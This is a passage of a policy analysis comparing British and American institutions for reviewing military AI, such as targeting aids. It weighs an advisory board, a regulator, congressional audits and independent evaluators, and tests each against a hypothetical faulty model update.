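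These officers make sure their organisation has rules, training and a way to pass problems upwards. Every year they submit a statement that the organisation is following the policy, with auditable evidence. They are not "developers, testers, or certifiers" of AI systems. The teams that build and use the systems manage most of the risks, at the lowest level the ministry considers appropriate. Uses that are especially novel, risky or contentious may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

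The ministry gets some outside advice from an ethics panel that includes academics, companies and critics of military AI. The panel has met ten times since 2021, helped write the ministry's AI principles, and has reviewed draft policies and real cases, but it only advises.

This is uncomfortably close to how the ministry handled the Nimrod, with a project team collecting the evidence and a senior person in the same organisation vouching for the process. The ministry does admit its main weakness, a shortage of people who understand AI. All the officers raised the problem in their statements. Without such people, an AI assurance file could easily become as lamentable as the Nimrod safety case.

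The Defence Safety Authority also named AI and automation among the new challenges for safety in its previous annual report. Its latest report warns that organisations in a hurry are bypassing the usual checks, and that the armed forces are accepting some equipment that does not comply with the law. The main example is small drones, now used by many units that know little about aviation rules.

### The Pentagon's testing office

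The American body, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is older. Congress created it in 1983 after a 91–5 Senate vote. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress trace the decision to scandals such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

The services run most operational tests themselves, and DOT&E checks that the tests are realistic enough and reports on the results. The president nominates the director, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director can see any Pentagon records he or she considers necessary, and reports to both the Secretary and Congress.

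DOT&E can stop a test by refusing to approve the test plan. A major weapon also cannot go into full production until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on it. But the services can buy a limited number before then, and the office cannot reject a weapon for failing its tests. The Secretary can approve full production even if the report is damning.

Internal review still produces a lot of useful bad news. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans that year. It judged the combat effectiveness of 11 systems and found four fully effective, compared with about half over the previous nine years. Of the 13 systems it judged for suitability, which includes reliability and training, three passed. These samples are small, and the services may fix many of the faults, but a programme manager would have had little reason to publish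 such figures.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It then had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He also ordered its contractor support to end within seven days. In the memo ordering the cuts, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

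According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, he also named Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. Quade, who was to carry out the cuts, was still performing those duties in March 2026, and the Senate had not confirmed him as director.

A year later, staff told GAO that they had more programmes to follow, sometimes in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. Losing the contractors cut off their access to test data for about two months, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also shows that the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates how much oversight the Pentagon lost.

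The office has partly recovered. By January 2026 it had 45 civilian posts, 28 of them in the four areas that follow weapon programmes. That is about six programmes for each post, not counting military staff.

Programmes on a fast-track buying route are a bigger gap in oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 of them. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault DOT&E had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but auditors would also find it hard to detect a fault that nobody had tested for.

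Hegseth accepts this risk for much the same reason he accepts risk with AI, which is that he considers delay dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. But by May 2026 he had given Congress no analysis of the risks of cutting the testers, and the office had missed Congress's deadline for a report on the cuts' effects.

The public can also see less now. By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the end of public reporting a month later. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, has put copies online. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, so members can still get the findings, but they may have to publish the reports themselves.

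### Its capacity for AI

The reorganisation closed the DOT&E directorate that handled emerging technologies, strategy and policy, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. It is unclear how many of the remaining staff know much about AI. The office wrote in its annual report that measuring the risks of AI systems takes experts in software integration and data analysis, and it planned to study where the Pentagon's testing workforce lacks expertise.

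DOT&E is still working on AI testing. In fiscal year 2025 it completed a report for a Senate committee about testing whether AI systems can survive attack. It also wants to build diagnostic tools into military software so that testers can spot faults while the software is in use. That would suit AI models, which change too often for a single test before release to be enough.

It is also interested in how people cope with the systems they use. The annual report calls it "more critical than ever" to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as the military uses more AI. A targeting aid needs this sort of test because its safety depends on whether a tired officer notices its mistakes.

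### How each would handle a new targeting aid

The table compares the two bodies before they meet the Army's target-ranking program.

| | Defence Safety Authority | DOT&E |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its head | The government appoints a senior officer, currently an air marshal; no Act of Parliament protects the post | The president, with the Senate's consent; the president must explain a dismissal to Congress |
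| What it can stop | Unsafe activities, including flying | Inadequate test plans, and full production of major weapons until testing is complete |
| What it can see | Most defence activities, through inspections and accident investigations | Any Pentagon records the director considers necessary |
| To whom it reports | The Secretary of State for Defence, with a public annual report | The Secretary of Defense and Congress |

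If the British Army bought the program, the project team would gather evidence that it works, and the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer would make sure the team had a process for doing so. A minister might have to approve the program because it helps to choose targets. The Military Aviation Authority would regulate the drone that carries the camera, but probably not the program, because it runs on a computer at headquarters and not on an aircraft that could crash.

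The Defence Safety Authority might investigate after an accident. If the program directed fire at British troops, the ministry would have to investigate any deaths from which it could learn something important. The ministry's policy also calls for inquiries when civilians die or suffer serious injuries. But the three inquiries the authority published that year were about a lorry crash, combat training and a machine gun on a firing range. The same investigators probably would not examine a strike on the wrong house abroad.

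If the US Army bought the program, review would depend first on whether DOT&E put it on its oversight list. DOT&E could do so, because it can list any system that provides a critical combat capability, even a cheap one. However, its fiscal 2025 report has no separate entry for Maven, and the Army might well buy the new program through a fast-track route.

If the program did make the list, the office could insist on a demanding test. Real staff officers would use the program for a full shift, with decoys, bad weather and a realistic number of targets to review. The testers would know the right answers and ensure that some of the program's suggestions were wrong. If the officers approved 18 of 20 wrong targets, Congress would learn that human approval was a weak safeguard.

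The office's legal power is poorly suited to software, though. Holding back full production matters for a missile because a factory needs months to build thousands of them. But the Army could give a "limited" release of a program to every headquarters in an afternoon, and could replace the model a month after the test. DOT&E would need the power to require a new test before an important update goes into use, which Congress has not clearly given it.

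Britain could close its own gap in oversight more easily, at least in principle, because the Defence Safety Authority can already stop dangerous activities. The Ministry of Defence could extend the authority's remit to decision-support systems and the people they might harm. The authority would then have to hire AI experts, whom the rest of the ministry is also struggling to find.

### What an inside reviewer is good for

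The biggest advantage of an inside reviewer is access. The Board's staff asked for a meeting about fire protection in Nevada for five months without success. An inside reviewer with a good working relationship can call the engineer. It can also see classified data and watch a system in use, and people may admit problems to a colleague that they would hide from an outsider.

A reviewer inside the department can also work quickly. The MAA worked with one organisation on a special clearance to test and field small drones rapidly. The Defence Safety Authority issues urgent warnings before it finishes its accident inquiries. Involving testers early can save time too, and GAO recommended it in December 2025 as one of 13 recommendations on weapons testing. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, but had not carried out any of them by August, according to Warren's office.

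A reviewer inside the department is also faster to create than one outside it. The UK Ministry of Defence had its military aviation regulator running within a year of the Nimrod review, while Congress spent 16 months debating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which then took another year to start work.

A minister can set up an internal review body quickly, but can also dismantle it just as quickly. The Defence Safety Authority gets its powers from a charter issued by the Secretary of State, so a later Secretary could narrow them. Nobody seems to be trying to, but the authority already has vacancies in its fire safety regulator, and it belongs to the same ministry as the people it stops from flying.

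DOT&E had much better legal protection, and it still lost most of its posts. Hegseth was able to cut its staff without changing the law or the office's duties, dismissing a confirmed director or winning a vote. The cuts also removed the senior civilian deputies, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general in disputes with the services. A more junior official will find it harder to tell a general that a test was inadequate.

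Congress has tried to repair the damage through section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and her colleagues say the Pentagon is not complying, but the Pentagon can answer that 45 people are enough. A minimum number of staff would be harder to dispute, as would a rule that the director's own budget request goes to Congress unedited, so that members can see what the Secretary cut.

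GAO has also suggested that Congress consider whether to put fast-track programmes explicitly under the office's oversight, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. Congress could add to the oversight list any AI system that recommends targets, regardless of what it costs or how the Pentagon buys it. That would stop a service from avoiding review by choosing a different buying route, but it would also give a small office more work, so the office would need more staff.

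## Options for review from outside the defence department

Hegseth could shrink the Pentagon's testing office quickly because it works for him. A reviewer outside the department would be harder for a Secretary to weaken, but it would have to fight for the access that insiders get automatically. Congress could create an advisory board like the one for the nuclear weapons complex, or a regulator whose approval the Pentagon would need. It could also rely more on its own auditors, or have outside specialists test the software. A good test of each option is how it would handle an ordinary event, such as a supplier releasing a new language model that the Pentagon wants inside a targeting program within 30 days.

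### An advisory board for military AI

Congress could create the board by law, as it did in 1988. A president could set one up faster by executive order, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. Neither armed services committee mentions such a board in the summaries of its 2027 defence bill. Nguyen's proposal that Congress fund independent evaluation is related, but it would not require a board.

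The board's jurisdiction should depend on what the software does, because price and number of users are poor guides to how dangerous it is. The House Armed Services Committee's bill offers useful wording, covering AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That includes the Army's drone and its target-ranking program. Congress could add software whose faults might kill troops, such as maintenance forecasts for aircraft. The board would have no authority to judge whether a war is wise or a target is lawful, and it could ignore chatbots that write memos.

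The nuclear Board's model of five members, with no more than three from one party, would also work for military AI. Its members should include people who have tested AI models, run military trials, studied how tired people use computers and investigated civilian casualties. A strict ban on ties to suppliers would exclude many of the best candidates, so Congress might instead require members to sell their shares and wait a year after leaving a company before joining. The board could also use outside experts. Under its founding law, the nuclear Board can get advice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and hire the National Academies.

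That law tells the nuclear Board to investigate any event or practice that it decides may harm public health and safety. An AI board would need the same power, but it would often not know that anything had happened. The Pentagon should therefore have to notify it of:

- a new type of covered system, before its first use in operations;
- a new model or important update in a covered system;
- any waiver of a testing or safety rule;
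- a strike that hits the wrong people or place while a covered system is in use, within three days and with the records preserved.

The board would need two timetables. The nuclear Board's deadlines, 45 days for an answer and 90 more for a plan, would suit advice on test methods or recurring faults. For a particular update, the Pentagon could send the board its test results at least ten days before release. The board would have three days to send an urgent notice, and the Secretary would have five days to accept or reject it in writing, with a copy to the defence committees. These numbers are debatable, but much longer ones would not fit into a month.

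Many of these answers would be classified, which would reduce the publicity that gave the nuclear Board its influence. The AI board could still publish how many notices it had sent and how many the Secretary had rejected.

### Repairing the nuclear model

An AI board governed by a law like the nuclear Board's current one could lose its quorum in the same way. The simplest fix is to let members serve until they are replaced, as the nuclear Board's members originally could. Deadlines for nominations are a weaker remedy. The 1988 law gave the president 180 days to nominate the first members and required a report to Congress every 90 days if he was late, so a president who didn't want a board could keep sending reports instead of nominating anyone.

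Members who stay on past their terms are vulnerable because the president can replace them whenever they become inconvenient. Congress could require the president to explain any dismissal, as it does for the head of the testing office.

The law should also say what happens if the members leave anyway. Senior staff could automatically inherit the powers to investigate, demand reports and send urgent notices, which would prevent disputes over whether a departed chairman had delegated them properly. This is easier to justify for an advisory board than for a regulator, because the board's unelected staff could demand an answer but not stop anything.

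Access requests need a deadline that the board can enforce in court. If the Pentagon did not answer within, say, ten working days, the law could treat its silence as a refusal and let the board sue. The court could hear the case in private. But judges are often reluctant to overrule the executive on secrets, and the model in dispute could easily be out of use before the case ended. Congress could add a faster penalty by withholding part of the CDAO's budget until the board certified that it had access. Congress used a similar method in 2008, when it limited funds for a building at Los Alamos until the nuclear Board was satisfied with the design.

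The law would have to grant the right to sue explicitly. GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, and a judge ruled that it lacked standing. A board inside the executive branch would also have the problem that the Justice Department normally represents both sides.

Congress could avoid some of this by putting the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. The president appoints the head of GAO from a list that congressional leaders recommend, but only Congress can remove that person. A similar arrangement would protect the board's members much better than a five-year term does. It would probably work only for an advisory board, because the Supreme Court has ruled that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

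Protecting the board's funding is simpler. The board could send its budget request directly to Congress, and the law could set a minimum number of staff. A Secretary could not then cut the board's money, though Congress still could. One-thousandth of the Pentagon's AI-related request for 2027 would be $58.5 million, more than three times what the nuclear Board cost each year in the late 1990s, without adjusting for inflation.

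Even with all these repairs, the Secretary could reject every notice. The board would then depend on Congress caring about the rejections.

### A regulator that must approve high-risk systems

Under external regulation, the Army could not use a high-risk system until a separate agency had approved it. The agency could also order changes and suspend its approval if the system performed badly. Fining the Army would only move money from one federal account to another, but the agency could fine a supplier that hid a fault.

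Congress would again have to pass a law, this time to let a civilian agency forbid weapons, and that would start a constitutional argument. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, but it also makes the president their commander in chief. A president could object to the agency forbidding a weapon in the middle of a war. The objection is weaker before a system reaches the troops, and Congress already requires operational testing of major weapons before full production.

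A regulator's biggest practical advantage might be access to evidence. If NNSA had needed the nuclear Board's approval for its fire-safety exemption in Nevada, it would have had a strong reason to meet the Board's staff. An AI regulator would need cleared staff and secure rooms, but the Pentagon would have to supply that evidence.

A regulator can limit delays from outside review by approving planned updates in advance instead of reviewing each one separately. The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing what they expect to change and how they will test each change. Once it approves the plan, they can make those changes without applying again. A military regulator could likewise approve the test, the passing score and the conditions of use, and review an update only if it failed the test or went outside the plan.

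The regulator would also have to decide for itself which systems were high-risk. Otherwise, it would leave the same gap as at Dugway, and the Army would be tempted to describe a targeting program as a planning aid.

Conway estimated that putting DOE under the NRC would have cost up to $200 million a year in the 1990s, which is a rough guide to the cost of an outside regulator for military AI. An AI regulator might need fewer people, since many military tools share a few models, but they would be expensive to employ. If it cost $400 million a year, roughly the top of Conway's range after inflation, that would be about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's AI request.

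The most likely failure is that commanders would bypass a slow regulator by asking for emergency waivers, which would eventually become routine. A regulator that tried to avoid this by approving everything quickly would be worse than no regulator, because officers would trust its approval.

Some people want stronger outside rules for military AI without proposing a licensing agency. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and a regulator could enforce those requirements. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi wants prohibitions, safeguards and oversight for military AI itself. Ajanovic argues that checking a system only when it enters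 the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained it.

The EU is far from having such a regulator. Besliu reports that no single EU institution can track AI systems paid for by the European Defence Fund once the projects end. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says that national sovereignty rules out central oversight, but that military AI is still governed because defence procurement and certification standards are mandatory in practice. His point is fair when the question is whether a system meets its specification, but it is less reassuring when the army that wants the system also writes the specification.

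### Congress and its auditors

Congress can already investigate the Pentagon, cut its budget or change the law without creating a new agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to most federal records, with exceptions for some intelligence work, and its staff can get security clearances. For its April 2026 report on AI purchases, GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the Pentagon to choose four for detailed study.

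That audit took 18 months, which is too slow to catch a fault in a particular model. It also covered purchasing and did not test any software. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation, as it usually does, but was not required to. Still, audits are cheap, and GAO can return to a subject for years, as it has in its many reports on the weapons complex.

Congress has already given the Pentagon several reporting duties. The 2026 defence act requires the model assessments in section 1533. It also created a steering committee on advanced AI that must report to the defence committees by the beginning of 2027, according to ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for several of these measures. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of autonomous weapons waivers, according to the legal think tank LawAI. Under all of these duties, the Pentagon does the assessment itself.

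The bills for 2027 would go further. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate committee's text would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which an investigator would need after a mistaken strike. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

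The text bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. It also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed", so its members evidently do not see the safety rules as a reason to slow down.

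The Senate text assigns DOT&E, the office Hegseth cut, to check that systems work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office will struggle to do these checks.

The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it explicitly covers software that only makes recommendations. It would require the Pentagon to set rules on testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" after changes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said traditional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision.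 Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

Neither version had become law by mid-November. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, Small Wars Journal reported. On 14 July, Democrats blocked the bill over the Iran war, and the 50–46 vote in favour fell short of the 60 votes it needed (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212, under a rule that attached it to a contentious voting bill before it went to the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, Time).

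No compromise between the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence authorization bill seems to have appeared by early December. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the Senate bill by its number, S. 4784. *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026) reported that Republicans had only weeks left before a Democratic majority took over. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

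The AI provisions had some support from both parties, and almost none of the fight over the bill was about them. Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote one of the amendments on human control, voted against the whole bill in committee, partly because of its cost. A recurring weakness of oversight by Congress is that a sensible rule on testing can fail because of a dispute about a war or voter identification.

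### Outside evaluators

Outside specialists could start testing military AI without a new law. Section 1533 already lets the Pentagon use other federal agencies' assessments, and the Pentagon could also hire private evaluators. The obvious government candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It is outside the Pentagon, but both answer to the president.

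Klyman and Piliero's proposal for risk assessments in secure facilities is similar. But a model that does well in a civilian laboratory may do badly inside Maven, where it has different instructions and works with classified data. Evaluators would need clearances and access to the whole targeting program, including the screens that officers see.

AI companies agreed to something similar in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

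The supplier would probably want to redact trade secrets from the evaluators' reports, and the Pentagon would want to redact military secrets. Some redactions would be reasonable, but others could remove the most important evidence. The full report should therefore go automatically to the defence committees, and the evaluators should be free to say publicly whether the redacted version is misleading.

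Evaluators of military AI would need permission from both the supplier and the Pentagon, and either could delay them. If the CDAO chose and paid the evaluators, it could drop a firm that found too many faults. QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod showed that formal independence is not enough. Congress could instead pay the evaluators through a civilian agency and let that agency choose them.

### When the supplier sets the conditions

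Suppliers can also limit military AI by contract, as Anthropic tried to do. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

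In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This timeline comes from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

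The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier with strong objections might interfere with the model. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and no commander wants software that may refuse to work during a battle. Anthropic told the court that the label was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority.

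In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate supply chain risk designation, made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

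Neither ruling settles whether the contract's limits were good safety policy, and those limits were narrow. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, used Claude inside Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons did not prevent this, presumably because officers still approved the targets. The limits therefore did not cover the use where an undetected error could do the most damage.

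A contract is a poor substitute for public oversight for other reasons too. Only the company and the Pentagon can enforce it, not the people most likely to be harmed by a fault. The company may not be able to see how the military uses its model on a classified network. The Pentagon can also switch to another company with looser terms. Other companies may have learned from the dispute not to tell the Pentagon that a model is unfit for some purpose.

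Contracts can help an overseer by giving it the right to test models and see fault reports. But GAO found in April that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. Those lessons could cover contract terms on testing and data rights.

### A new model due in 30 days

Suppose the Army's target-ranking program uses a language model to read intelligence reports and explain why each site is on the list. The supplier releases a new version, and the Army wants it within 30 days. The new version finds more real missile launchers, but when it summarises long reports, it more often leaves out the word "unconfirmed", so an old guess reads like a fact. In 500 test reports with this warning, the old version left it out 5 times (1 percent) and the new version left it out 40 times (8 percent).

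**The advisory board** would get the test results by day 20 and send an urgent notice by day 23. The Secretary would have to answer by day 28. He could delay the update, have the program show warnings in a separate box, or release it anyway and tell the defence committees why. Under the nuclear Board's normal rules, his comment period on a draft would take the whole month.

The regulator would have approved in advance a plan that allowed updates to drop at most, say, 2 percent of warnings. The new version fails the test, so the Army keeps the old one until the supplier fixes the fault or the regulator grants a waiver. If it had passed, the Army could have released it right after the test. The drawback is that troops have to wait for a model that is better at finding launchers, and some could die because of the delay.

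**Congress** probably would not hear about the update within 30 days. GAO's last audit took 18 months, and if one that long began on the release date, the Army would probably have replaced the model several times before it ended. But if the Senate's text became law, the program would keep records of how it had ranked each target. An auditor could use those records to discover that successive versions had dropped warnings, and Congress could then require a test for dropped warnings.

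**The evaluators** might find the fault first, perhaps before the release if the supplier gave them early access. The supplier could then correct the model for all its customers. But if the evaluators reported only to the CDAO, which has to show how fast it deploys new models, the update might still go out on day 30 with the fault in it.

If nobody had thought to test for missing warnings, however, the board and the regulator would both approve a bad update because its scores were good. Evaluators who were free to explore the program would have the best chance of noticing the problem.

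| | Advisory board | External regulator | Congress and GAO | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New law | New law, with a likely constitutional dispute | Existing powers; the 2027 bills would add duties | Section 1533 and contracts |
| Main power | Demands a written answer | Approves, suspends and fines suppliers | Changes laws and budgets; GAO only advises | Tests and reports |
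| Access to secrets | By right, but may need a court | Strong, because the Pentagon needs its approval | Broad by law, slower in practice | Depends on the Pentagon and the supplier |
| Speed | About a week for urgent notices; months for other advice | Days for changes within an approved plan; longer for others | Months or years | Days or weeks |
| Yearly cost | Tens of millions of dollars | Perhaps hundreds of millions | Small additional cost | Probably small, depending on how many systems they test |
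| Likely failure | The Secretary ignores it, or it loses its members | Routine waivers or hasty approvals | Attention moves elsewhere | The client buries the report or drops the evaluator |
| Related proposals | Nguyen's call for independent evaluation | Schiff's design rules; the 1995 plan for DOE | House and Senate bills for 2027 | Klyman and Piliero's secure assessments |
| The faulty update | The Secretary must decide openly or tell Congress why | The Army keeps the old version | Found later, if at all | Found early, but perhaps released anyway |
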